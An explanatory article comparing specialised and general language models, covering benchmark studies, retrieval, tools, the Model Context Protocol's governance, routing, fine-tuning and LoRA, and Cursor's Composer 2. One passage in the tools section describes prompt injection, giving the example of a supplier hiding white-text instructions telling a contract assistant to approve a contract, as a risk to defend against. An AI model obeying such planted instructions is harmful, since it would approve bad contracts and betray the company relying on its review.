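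Bridgewater adds that newer general models are hardly improving on these tasks, citing GPT 5.4, which cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 and was only slightly more accurate. But those are two closely spaced releases from one developer, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models. Only rerunning the comparison could show how much of the 6.5-point lead remains.

### A small model for money-laundering rules

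*Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates* (Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, September 2025), a study from the Regulatory Genome Project at Cambridge Judge Business School, found a larger gap. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop had models tag each of 713 pages of anti-money-laundering rules with any of 164 obligations that applied. The specialised model was an open-weight Mistral model with 24 billion weights, fine-tuned by RegGenome, a company that grew out of Cambridge research and employs Ashton-Lelliott.

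Because a page can have several tags, the study used a measure called F1. If *P* is the share of the model's tags that are right and *R* is the share of the right tags that the model found,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The specialised model scored 0.58, compared with 0.42 for the best general model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.31 for the original Mistral model. One run over all the pages cost $0.20 with the specialised model and $16 with Gemini. A score of 0.58 still means many wrong or missing tags, and Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop intend the model to assist a human analyst, not replace one.

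Cambridge Judge Business School's *Study* (2025) puts the gain at 38%, rising to 72% on a second set of rules about cryptocurrency. The 72% figure compares the specialised model's score of 0.50 with Gemini's 0.29. But the best general model on that set was Grok-4, which scored 0.31, and the gain over it is 61%. The lead is still large, but a deployer choosing a model needs to know how it compares with the best alternative.

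All the models received essentially the same prompt. This was fair in one way, but it made the test weaker than Bridgewater's, where the researchers worked to find prompts that suited the general models. GPT-5 scored only 0.31 on the money-laundering pages, the same as the untrained Mistral model. Perhaps the prompt suited GPT-5 badly, or perhaps the score depended largely on RegGenome's own tagging conventions, which even a very capable model can't work out.

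Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop ran each general model five times with settings meant to minimise randomness. GPT-5's score for a given obligation still changed by an average of 6.4 points between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed. The specialised model and the untrained Mistral model were both very steady, so their steadiness had little to do with specialisation. It came from running them on the researchers' own machine with fixed random settings.

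Fixed settings also make a model repeat its wrong answers, so running the same page again reveals nothing new. Changing the wording slightly, as Kelly and colleagues did, can show whether an answer depends on the exact phrasing.

### Two general models' wins in 2023

Earlier comparisons had favoured BloombergGPT, the finance model that GPT-4 overtook. Bloomberg trained the model, which had 50 billion weights, from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. It presented BloombergGPT in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, so its researchers could not have compared the two. Anyone who relied on their results a few months later would have been using an outdated comparison.

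In medicine, Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, published by Microsoft researchers in November 2023, reported that GPT-4 reached 90.2% without any further medical training. The researchers' system gave GPT-4 similar solved questions as examples, had it reason through each problem, and took a vote over several attempts with the answer options in different orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored about 82%, so a comparison using only that prompt would have favoured Med-PaLM 2.

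Exam questions contain the facts needed to answer them and have agreed answers. GPT-4's exam result was therefore good evidence that it knew a lot of medicine, but weak evidence that it could apply one hospital's rules for urgent referrals.

### General models that design proteins

Goldfeder and colleagues gave proteins as their main example of work for a specialised model. In November 2026, however, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code.

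In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins intended to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, with at least one success for each target, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19%. The two rates come from separate experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

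In a second experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and related molecules. In one group, 128 of 182 new sequences attached to their targets, and in another, 179 of 272 did. These rates are much higher, but the models started from proteins that already worked.

The first experiment tested a combination of general and specialised models, so it can't show how well either would do alone. A direct comparison would keep the same specialised models for the sequences and the selection and change only the model that designs the shapes. OpenAI did compare models on shape design alone, using MotifBench, a computer-scored test of building a protein around a required feature. Whether the general or the specialised model did better depended on which OpenAI model was tested. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, the specialised model, but OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded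 with 43.7% of its designs, against RFdiffusion's 27.8%.

The best specialised model still leads on a related task, ranking variants of a protein by how well they would work. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) describes a benchmark in which 13 general models did this without tools or structural data. The best of them beat most specialised predictors that also used only the sequence, but not the leading specialised model. In other tests in the paper, two recent Claude models predicted the next amino acid about as well as dedicated protein models, while models from other developers showed little or no such ability. A deployer that tries only one general model may therefore underestimate what general models can do.

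### What separates the cases

| Case | Which did better | Were the right answers public? | Did the task draw on wide knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater's document filters | Specialised | No | Some |
| Money-laundering rules | Specialised | Partly | Little |
| Database queries | Specialised | Yes, with many errors | Some |
| Medical exam questions, 2023 | General | Yes | A lot |
| Designing protein shapes, 2026 | General, by the newest model | Partly | A lot |

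The clearest difference is whether a general model could have learned the right answers from public text. Medical textbooks and past exam questions are widely available, but the preferences of Bridgewater's investors were not public, and the investors had trouble putting them into words. The Decoder takes the result as a sign that companies still hold large amounts of data and expertise that the leading developers have not absorbed.

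Bridgewater makes the stronger claim that the investors' own labels, "not merely public financial text", made the difference. Its experiments partly support this. Models trained on the vendors' faulty labels did badly, so label quality clearly mattered, but the researchers reported no test of a model trained only on public financial text.

The Cambridge results loosely fit the same explanation. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop expected general models to struggle more with cryptocurrency rules than with money-laundering standards, which have been public and fairly settled for decades. The specialised model's lead over the best general model was 0.19 on cryptocurrency rules, compared with 0.16 on money-laundering standards. That difference is small, and the cryptocurrency set also had more categories, 190 compared with 164.

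A specialised model can beat general ones even when the internet is full of examples of the task, as it is with database queries. Zhu and colleagues trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on a corrected version of BIRD's training data. The resulting model answered 91.4% of questions correctly on a single try, while GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s, and it cost 12% to 15% as much as they did. Zhu and colleagues attribute the task's difficulty to ambiguous questions and to databases whose layout makes sense only in context. Private answers favour a specialised model, but it also helps if a computer can check answers easily, because the model can then practise on a large number of problems.

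A specialised model loses some of its value when the task changes. RegGenome built a second version to handle sets of categories it had not trained on. It scored 0.38, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.42 on the money-laundering categories, though the RegGenome model was still far cheaper to run. Bridgewater could face a similar problem if Greenland began to move financial markets. An analyst could add a sentence to a general model's prompt that morning, but the specialised model might need newly labelled articles and retraining.

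Knowledge from outside the task is harder to assess, because specialised models often have a lot of it. Judging that the Greenland article could be ignored takes some understanding of politics, which Bridgewater's model presumably got from Qwen's broad pretraining. The specialised models that won on document filtering, money-laundering rules and database queries all began as foundation models. BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained from scratch, lost to GPT-4. These cases are good evidence for training a broad model further on a particular job, but much weaker evidence for training a narrow one from scratch.

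## Specialising a model without changing its weights

A deployer can make a general model much better at one job by changing only what the model receives with each request and which other software it can use. Because the weights stay the same, the deployer doesn't have to train anything and can undo a bad change in minutes. The drawback is that the model retains nothing between requests.

For example, a company's lawyers might check supplier contracts against a house policy that requires the supplier to accept liability for at least a year's fees and forbids contracts that renew automatically without 60 days' notice. They want an assistant that reads a draft, flags each clause that breaks the policy and suggests better wording.

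### Instructions and worked examples

The company would start by writing instructions. Its software sends them and the contract as one prompt, and the model computes every token of its answer from the whole prompt. The software has to resend the instructions with each new contract, but this costs little because the contract is usually far longer.

Instructions can cover whatever the staff can state, such as the policy, the format of the answer and what to do when a contract doesn't address some point. Fuller instructions and better questions made a large difference in Bridgewater's tests. *Context Matters* (2026), a Northeastern University blog post about software that assigns invoices to accounts, compares a model that relies on such instructions to an educated person whose only training in the customer's practice is the prompt.

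A gap in the instructions usually causes repeated mistakes of the same kind. If the assistant keeps approving contracts that exclude data breaches from the supplier's liability, its instructions may not include the fact that exclusions matter. Adding a sentence about exclusions is a quick way to check whether that is the cause.

Lawyers may struggle to define an "unusually one-sided" clause but can easily pick out ten of them. Their decisions can go into the prompt as worked examples, each with a clause, a verdict and a short reason. Examples improved GPT-3's results on a trivia test and can help here too, but lawyers have to choose and check them, and each one adds tokens to every request.

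The model may also imitate the wrong feature of the examples. If all five examples end in a warning, it may warn about nearly every clause, and if they all come from software contracts, it may do badly on a cleaning contract. Including acceptable clauses and near misses helps.

### Retrieval

A company with thousands of contracts and a long policy manual can't fit them all in the prompt. A model's context window limits how many tokens it can take in at once, and the company pays for each token. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) selects the passages that seem relevant and puts only those in the prompt.

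Software first cuts the documents into passages and uses a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a new contract arrives, the software computes an embedding for each clause, finds the stored passages with the closest embeddings and pastes their text into the prompt. For invoices, *Context Matters* suggests retrieving a few similar past invoices and the accounts that clerks chose for them. The contract assistant could likewise retrieve similar clauses and the lawyers' decisions on them, instead of showing the same five examples every time.

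Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, recommends retrieval for information that changes or is too large to put into a model's weights. If a policy changes, staff can replace the document and the assistant will use the new version that day. But somebody has to build the index, keep it up to date and stop staff on one deal from retrieving confidential passages from another.

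Retrieval can fail in two ways that look the same to the user. The search may return the wrong passage, such as last year's policy, and the assistant then gives a wrong answer with a convincing citation. Or the search may return the right passage but the model fails to apply it. Staff can tell which has happened by pasting the correct passage into the prompt. If the answer is still wrong, improving the search won't help.

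### Tools and agent programs

A language model on its own can only produce text. As Rafael Granados describes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the model suggests a list of steps, and the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email.

A deployer gives a model tools by listing each tool's name, purpose and required inputs in the prompt. To use one, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The contract assistant could look up what the company paid a supplier last year and compare that with the liability limit in the draft. A tool that links the model to an outside system, such as the payments database, is often called a connector.

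Many tool failures, such as looking up the wrong supplier, are visible in the log. A more serious risk is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document that the model reads. A supplier could add a line in white text telling the assistant to approve the contract. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) reports that testers found tools without safeguards could enable prompt injection and fraudulent emails. The company could let its assistant read the archive freely but require a person's approval before it writes to a supplier.

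In an agent program, a model uses tools in a loop. It plans the work, takes a step, checks the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes or reaches a limit. In a contract review, it might find that a definition on page 40 changes the meaning of clause 3, search the policy again and then confirm that every quoted passage appears in the contract. A plain text search can do that last check without a model.

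The software normally sends the whole conversation again at each step, so costs rise quickly. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *d*, then *k* calls to the model use

*kp* + *dk*(*k* − 1)/2

input tokens. The table assumes a 10,000-token contract, 500 output tokens per call, 1,000 tokens added to the conversation at each step, and invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Each row keeps the additions from the rows above it.

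| Method | Input tokens | Cost per contract | Main work to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (1,000 tokens) | 11,000 | 2.7 cents | Writing down the policy |
| Worked examples (2,000 tokens) | 13,000 | 3.1 cents | Choosing and checking examples |
| Retrieved passages (3,000 tokens) | 16,000 | 3.7 cents | Indexing documents, setting access rights |
| Two tool calls, so three calls to the model | 51,000 | 11.7 cents | Connecting systems, limiting permissions |
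| Agent program with twelve calls to the model | 258,000 | 57.6 cents | Designing the loop, its checks and its limits |

Many sellers charge less for input they have recently processed, which would reduce the last two figures. Even 57.6 cents is little compared with the cost of a lawyer's time.

An agent's early mistakes can spoil its later work. If it picks the wrong definition at the second step, it may carry out the next ten steps carefully and still reach a wrong answer. Asking the same model to check its work doesn't always help, because it may make the same mistake again.

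### C3 AI's coding test

C3 AI sells a platform on which companies build AI applications. Programmers describe data and business logic in C3 AI's own language, which is absent from public training data. In *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models*, Delgoshaie, Vaddi and colleagues (2026) tested how well general models could write code for it. In each of 97 tasks, the model had to complete an empty function from a description of what the function should do, and automatic tests checked the result.

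| System | Tasks passed | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| General models with one search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| General models as agents with tools and skill files | 60–61% | About 2 minutes |
| C3 AI's fine-tuned model | 74% | Under 1 second |

The general models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The search found relevant text, but Delgoshaie and colleagues saw no measurable improvement from adding it to the prompt. They conclude that the models lacked the fluency to use it. Lorica similarly interprets the result as showing that the models had the information but hadn't learned how the system worked.

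With the same weights, the models passed more than five times as many tasks once they had tools, better guidance and time to work in steps. They could therefore work out a good deal of C3 AI's system, much as a person who can't write a good letter in Finnish in two seconds might produce a passable one in an afternoon with a dictionary and grammar. But the models had to repeat this work for every request, whereas fine-tuning does much of it once, in advance.

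The agents had both extra time and extra material, so the test can't show how much each contributed to their gain. C3 AI, which sells AI services, was also testing its own platform. With 97 tasks, the standard error of the difference between 60% and 74% is about 6.7 points, so the fine-tuned model's lead is roughly two standard errors. The gap between 11% and 60% is far too large to be luck.

Contract review should be an easier case for retrieval. General models are pretrained on many contracts, and the house policy adds only a little new information. A two-minute wait also matters less to a lawyer who will read the review later than to a programmer waiting for the next line of code.

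### Extensions that work with more than one model

Connectors and written procedures take effort to build, so a company will want to keep using them if it changes models. Whether it can do so depends largely on who defines their format.

ChatGPT's first plugins, launched in March 2023, used OpenAI's own format. A company such as Expedia or Instacart supplied an API and a manifest, a short file describing what the plugin did and how to call it. ChatGPT put the documentation for the user's chosen plugins in the prompt. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected open standards to emerge.

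A year later, OpenAI closed the plugin system. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's forum, users could not start new conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024 and could continue existing ones only until 9 April. Zapier, which connects business applications, warned its customers that its ChatGPT plugin was ending. Plugin makers still had their APIs, but their work to fit ChatGPT's format was of little further use.

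The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for the same kind of connection. The company with the contract archive writes one small program, called a server, that offers functions such as "search signed contracts". Any AI application that supports the protocol can retrieve the list of functions from the server, pass their descriptions to whichever model it uses and send the model's requests back to the server. Connecting five AI applications to 40 business systems would take 200 custom connections. With a shared standard, each application and each system needs to support it only once, for a total of 45 implementations.

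OpenAI also built its 2025 toolkit for ChatGPT apps on MCP, and its *Build with the Apps SDK* states that these apps can run anywhere that adopts the standard.

MCP gives a model access to a system, and a skill gives it instructions for a job. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions and any scripts or reference documents the job needs. The lawyers could put their policy, checklist and approved wording into one. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* explains that Codex, the company's coding agent, first loads only each skill's name, description and location, and reads the full instructions when it needs them. If 100 skills had descriptions of 50 tokens and instructions of 2,000, the agent would start with about 5,000 tokens instead of the 200,000 in the full instructions.

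Anthropic developed this format as well and published it as an open standard in December 2025. By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms supported it, and people had published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Installations don't show how often people use a skill or whether it works. There is more direct evidence of use at Block, a payments company, where engineers share hundreds of skills and use them with four agents (Goose, Codex, Claude and Amp), according to Jones in *Agent Skills*.

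Jones notes that an agent still needs the right access and abilities to follow a skill. Instructions that staff have refined for one model may also work less well with another. The company can move the file in minutes, but it should rerun its test set before trusting the result.

### Who runs the Model Context Protocol

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it had co-founded with Block and OpenAI within the non-profit Linux Foundation. The fund's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, but each project controls its own technical direction, according to the MCP maintainers' blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The Stack, a technology news site, reported that eight companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, had each paid $350,000 for influence over the fund's strategy and spending.

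Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, seats belong to individuals, and no company has a reserved place. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who steer the specification. The rules describe the lead maintainers' role as "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a term from older open-source projects. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the rules, and these changes need approval from both two-thirds of the core maintainers and the Linux Foundation's legal entity for the project.

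Both lead maintainers work for Anthropic. An October 2026 announcement by the Agentic AI Foundation lists David Soria Parra as an Anthropic employee, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog did the same for Den Delimarsky when he joined Soria Parra as lead maintainer in April. Anthropic's staff therefore make the final technical decisions, though the company has no formal right to those positions. The specification's open licence limits this power, since competitors could copy the specification and develop their own version.

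Monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits rose from 97 million in December 2025 to nearly half a billion in July 2026, according to a post on its maintainers' blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems often download the same software many times, so downloads are a poor measure of the number of users. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, provides better evidence of use. Its director of AI strategy said in the same post that adoption of MCP was strong and that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month.

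An open standard can still create work for those who depend on it. The July 2026 version removed the sessions that some servers relied on, so their developers had to rewrite code. The maintainers now promise to give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

### Sending each request to a suitable model

A company that can switch models easily can also use several at once, with software called a router choosing a model for each request. The router may follow a fixed rule, such as sending all date extraction to a small model, or use a trained classifier to estimate how hard the request is. The company can also try a small model first and pass the request to a frontier model if the answer fails a check.

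Open standards also make this easier. Open Responses, which OpenAI contributed to the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026, is a shared format for requests to different providers' models.

Suppose the contract assistant handles 100,000 clauses a month, and that a frontier model costs 2 cents per clause, a small model 0.1 cents and the router 0.02 cents. (These figures are invented.) Sending every clause to the frontier model costs $2,000 a month. If the router sends 80% of clauses to the small model and the rest to the frontier model, the monthly bill is $80 for the small model, $400 for the frontier model and $20 for the router, or $500 in total.

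The saving of $1,500 can disappear if the small model makes more mistakes. Let *f*, *s* and *r* be the costs per clause of the frontier model, the small model and the router, *q* the share of clauses that go to the small model, and *m* the cost of correcting a mistake. Routing saves money only if the small model's extra error rate on its clauses is below

(*f* − *s* − *r*/*q*) / *m*.

If each mistake costs $1 to correct, the limit is 1.875%. If a missed liability clause costs $100 on average, the limit falls to less than 0.02%, and the company should send the small model only clauses on which it is almost never worse.

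Thomson Reuters, the information company, routes requests among several models in its legal assistant, CoCounsel. Its chief technology officer told Lorica that the company's own specialised model handles 5% to 10% of the assistant's inference, mainly bulk work such as reviewing large collections of contracts before a merger. Claude, OpenAI's models, Gemini and some smaller models do the rest. The specialised model is worthwhile there despite its small share of the work.

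### How much work small models can take over

Researchers at Nvidia, the chip designer, argued in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) that agents should use small models by default and large ones sparingly. They counted a model as small if it could run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion weights.

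They argue that an agent breaks a job into steps, many of them narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form for a tool. The surrounding software expects one exact format, so a model's ability to write in many others is unnecessary and sometimes causes errors. The researchers estimate that serving a model with 7 billion weights takes 10 to 30 times less response time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. The agent's logs also supply examples for fine-tuning a small model on each step. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, makes much the same recommendation but reserves large models for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgment and drawing together long documents.

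Some of the Nvidia researchers' evidence compares new small models with older large ones. For instance, they report that a family of models with at most 1.7 billion weights matched 70-billion-weight models from two years earlier. If a large model was already good enough at a fixed task like extracting dates two years ago, a small one may be good enough now. The comparison doesn't show that small models have caught up with the best current models.

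The researchers concede that the saving may disappear in practice. A provider that serves one general model to thousands of customers can keep its chips busy, while a company that runs its own small model for one task may leave its chips idle for much of the day. They also acknowledge the cost of hiring people to run the system, and say the question is unsettled.

Security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) disputes that the steps are narrow. In *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, he argues that work such as labelling emails and handling security alerts looks specialised, but that people do it better when they have wide experience. He expects companies to use general models that keep getting cheaper, together with good context. He accepts that many of these models will be small, so he disagrees with the Nvidia researchers mainly about whether to make them narrow.

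The Nvidia researchers answer this kind of objection by arguing that an agent can divide a job into steps so simple that broad understanding hardly matters. But even finding a contract's renewal date can require such understanding. The contract may renew on the anniversary of a "Commencement Date", which a schedule defines as the day of the first delivery, and the delivery record may be in another system. The model then has to recognise that the contract doesn't contain the answer. A router could easily send this question to the small model because it looks simple.

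Miessler relies on intuition rather than measurements, and the benchmark scores in the Nvidia paper reveal little about how models handle cases like the missing delivery date. The company could test its own steps by running a few hundred logged requests through both models and having lawyers mark the answers. It might find that the small model is reliable on payment terms but misses too many renewal dates, even though both tasks looked like simple extraction.

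## Specialising a model by further training

If the small model misses too many renewal dates, the company can train it on clauses that its lawyers have already marked. Training changes the model's weights, so the company no longer has to send the same guidance with every request. But somebody has to gather the training material, run the training and find out what else it changed.

| Method | What the model trains on | Where most of the cost usually falls | What it mainly changes |
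|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests paired with good answers | Experts' time | Judgment, format and style on one task |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, and a grader that scores attempts | The grader and a very large number of attempts | Success at work with several steps |
| Distillation | Another model's outputs | Running the other model | How closely a small model matches a large one |
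| Continued pretraining | A large body of text from one field | Computing power and text | Knowledge of the field |
| Training from scratch | Everything the model will ever learn from | Data, computing power and skilled staff | Everything |

### Supervised fine-tuning

Suppose the lawyers have marked 3,000 clauses, each with a verdict and a short reason. The training software feeds the model a clause and looks up the probability *p* that the model gives to each token of the lawyers' answer. The loss for that token is −ln *p*, so a token with a probability of 20% adds 1.61 to the loss and one with 80% adds 0.22. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average loss and moves on to the next batch of clauses. It usually goes through the whole set a few times.

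The computation often costs less than the labelling. At 500 tokens per example, three passes over 3,000 clauses use 4.5 million tokens, while pretraining can use tens of trillions. But if a lawyer spends five minutes labelling each clause, the full set takes 250 hours.

This method suits judgments that experts can make but can't easily explain, such as the Bridgewater investors' sense of which news matters. Its weakness is that the model gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because it is trained only on good answers. This matters more in a fifty-step job than in a single-step one.

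### Reinforcement learning against a grader

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. A common version has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to these differences.

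If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. The trainer therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes gets right, and often starts with some supervised fine-tuning so that the model can solve some of them. As the model improves, the trainer has to find harder tasks.

The grader can be a program that runs tests, an answer key, or another model with written criteria. A program can easily check a renewal date but cannot check whether a clause is "unusually one-sided", so for that the company would need a model as grader and would have to compare its scores with the lawyers'.

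Nobody has to write out example answers, and the model can find methods that an expert would not have shown it. But each attempt yields little information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, estimates roughly one bit per attempt for the usual training methods, because the feedback indicates only whether the attempt went better or worse than expected. In one of its experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, or about 320,000 in all.

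### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest form, the company has a frontier model mark 100,000 clauses and fine-tunes a small model on the results. At a hypothetical price of 2 cents per clause, the marking costs $2,000, far less than lawyers would charge. But the student also copies the teacher's mistakes, so lawyers still have to check a sample.

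A richer form uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. After "this agreement renews", the teacher might give 70% to "automatically" and 30% to "annually". A written answer would contain only one of the two words, but the probabilities also show that the other was reasonable. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* the student's, a common measure of the gap between them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

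Σ *p* · ln(*p*/*q*),

summed over all possible tokens. If the student gives 50% to each word, the gap is 0.082, and it falls to zero when the probabilities match.

The student can also write the answer itself while the teacher supplies the probabilities, as when DeepSeek combined its specialists. The student then learns what to do after its own errors, and it gets a signal for every token instead of one score at the end. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which sellers of closed models may not provide. (Rivals also use distillation to catch up with one another.)

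### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining keeps training a model to predict the next token, as in the original pretraining, but mostly on text from one field. It needs no labels, but it does need far more text than most companies own, so a publisher of legal material is better placed to try it than a company with a few thousand contracts.

The method is useful for filling gaps in a model's knowledge. A model that has never seen a programming language can't learn it well from a few hundred marked answers, but it may learn it from millions of lines of code. Afterwards, the model may follow instructions less reliably because it has been trained again to continue raw text. Trainers therefore usually add supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

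### Changing a small part of the weights

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. For each weight, the training software must also store the direction of the next change and some running averages, often at higher precision. According to Thinking Machines, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of that. Nearly all of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

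*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Only *B* and *A* change during training. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At a rank of 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

weights, or 0.8% of the original number.

At rank 1, *BA* is a multiplication table. *B* has one number for each row, *A* has one for each column, and each cell is the product of the two. The 8,192 numbers determine all 16.8 million changes, but only changes that fit this pattern are possible. At rank 16, *BA* is the sum of sixteen such tables, which allows more varied changes. Trainers also multiply *BA* by a constant, and they start *B* at zero so that the model is initially unchanged.

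LoRA saves computation too. For a square matrix with *N* rows, full fine-tuning takes about 3*N*² multiplications per token: *N*² to produce the output, *N*² to pass the error back, and *N*² to work out the change to the weights. LoRA replaces the third of these with a much smaller calculation, for a total of 2*N*² + 6*NR* at rank *R*. With *N* = 4,096 and *R* = 16, LoRA needs 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning.

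*B* and *A* together are called an adapter. One server can hold a base model and many adapters, and apply a different adapter to each customer's request. A company with ten specialised tasks then pays to run one large model instead of ten, which makes narrow uses cheaper to serve from a shared base.

### When LoRA is as good as full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines, which sells a training service, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Its researchers searched for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every case, because a poor setting can make either method look bad. On small and medium datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA reached the same error as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. When a dataset was too big for the adapter, LoRA learned more slowly.

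LoRA's results depended on how it was set up. It did worse when the researchers followed its inventors' recommendation to apply it only to the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. Training about 0.25 billion weights there gave worse results than training 0.24 billion in the other main layers, which hold most of the model's weights. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Its performance also fell more than full fine-tuning's when each training step used a large batch of examples.

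The number of weights in an adapter gives a rough limit on how much it can memorise. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that networks can store 2 bits per weight, and puts the information in typical training text at about 1 bit per token. A rank-16 adapter on all layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 44 million weights, so it could memorise roughly 90 million tokens. That is many times more than the 3,000 marked clauses need, but too little to hold the text from a continued pretraining run on billions of tokens. However, a model doesn't need to memorise a text to learn from it.

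Reinforcement learning needs even less adapter capacity. In Thinking Machines' mathematics tests, a rank-1 adapter performed as well as full fine-tuning. The 320,000 training attempts supplied at most about 320,000 bits of information, and a rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million weights.

Other researchers have found a gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA trailed full fine-tuning on code and mathematics but preserved more of what the base model could already do, according to Fireworks AI's *three tests to run before you switch from LoRa to FullFT*. *LoFT* (Tastan, 2026) proposes a variant of LoRA that substantially narrows the gap. These findings are compatible with those showing no gap if the studies that found one used datasets too large for their adapters or settings that suited LoRA badly. On one task, Fireworks, which sells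 training and inference, found that the best learning rate for LoRA was 80 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so a team that used the same rate for both would have learned little from the comparison.

Thinking Machines judged its supervised tests mainly by average error per token, which can hide failures on long tasks. Fireworks points out that a model with almost no training error can still fail when one wrong decision spoils the whole answer. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave very different structures in the weights, so models trained by the two methods may mark contracts equally well but behave differently on other work. LoRA is the sensible method to try first for a set of a few thousand examples. The case for full fine-tuning is stronger when the model has to absorb a large body of new text.

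### How Cursor made Composer 2

Cursor, a programming tool company that SpaceX has owned since August 2026, used several of these methods on one model, Composer 2. Cursor released it in March 2026 as an agent that reads a customer's code, edits files and runs commands.

Cursor's staff first compared three open-weight models on three tests to choose a base model, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The first test consisted of factual questions about programming, drawn from moments when earlier Composer models had needed to look something up. In the second, the model had to reconstruct a file after a long series of edits. The third measured how well the model predicted Cursor's own private code.

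| Base model | Programming questions (higher is better) | Errors in reconstructed files (lower is better) | Error in predicting Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

DeepSeek's model did best on two of the three tests, but the team chose Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They cite its strong overall results and its efficiency on their own systems. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them per token.

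The team deliberately ignored scores on coding-agent benchmarks when choosing a base model. Reinforcement learning can change an agent's skills so much that the base model's scores predict the final result poorly. Other deployers could also test a base model mainly on what their own training is least likely to fix.

Training began with continued pretraining on a mixture of mostly code. Most of this stage used passages of up to 32,000 tokens, and a shorter phase raised the limit to 256,000 so that the model could handle large projects. A brief round of supervised fine-tuning followed.

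To check that continued pretraining was worthwhile, the team ran a smaller experiment on a Qwen coding model with 30 billion weights. They gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put all three through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after fine-tuning also earned higher rewards after reinforcement learning. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, describes the link as reliable, though three versions of one model are weak evidence that it holds for another more than thirty times its size.

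The second stage was reinforcement learning in a copy of the product. Each attempt ran in its own virtual computer, with a codebase and the tools Composer would have when customers used it. The team also ran a duplicate of Cursor's servers so that functions such as code search would work as they do for customers. Building all this was a large engineering project, and it required an existing product like Cursor to copy.

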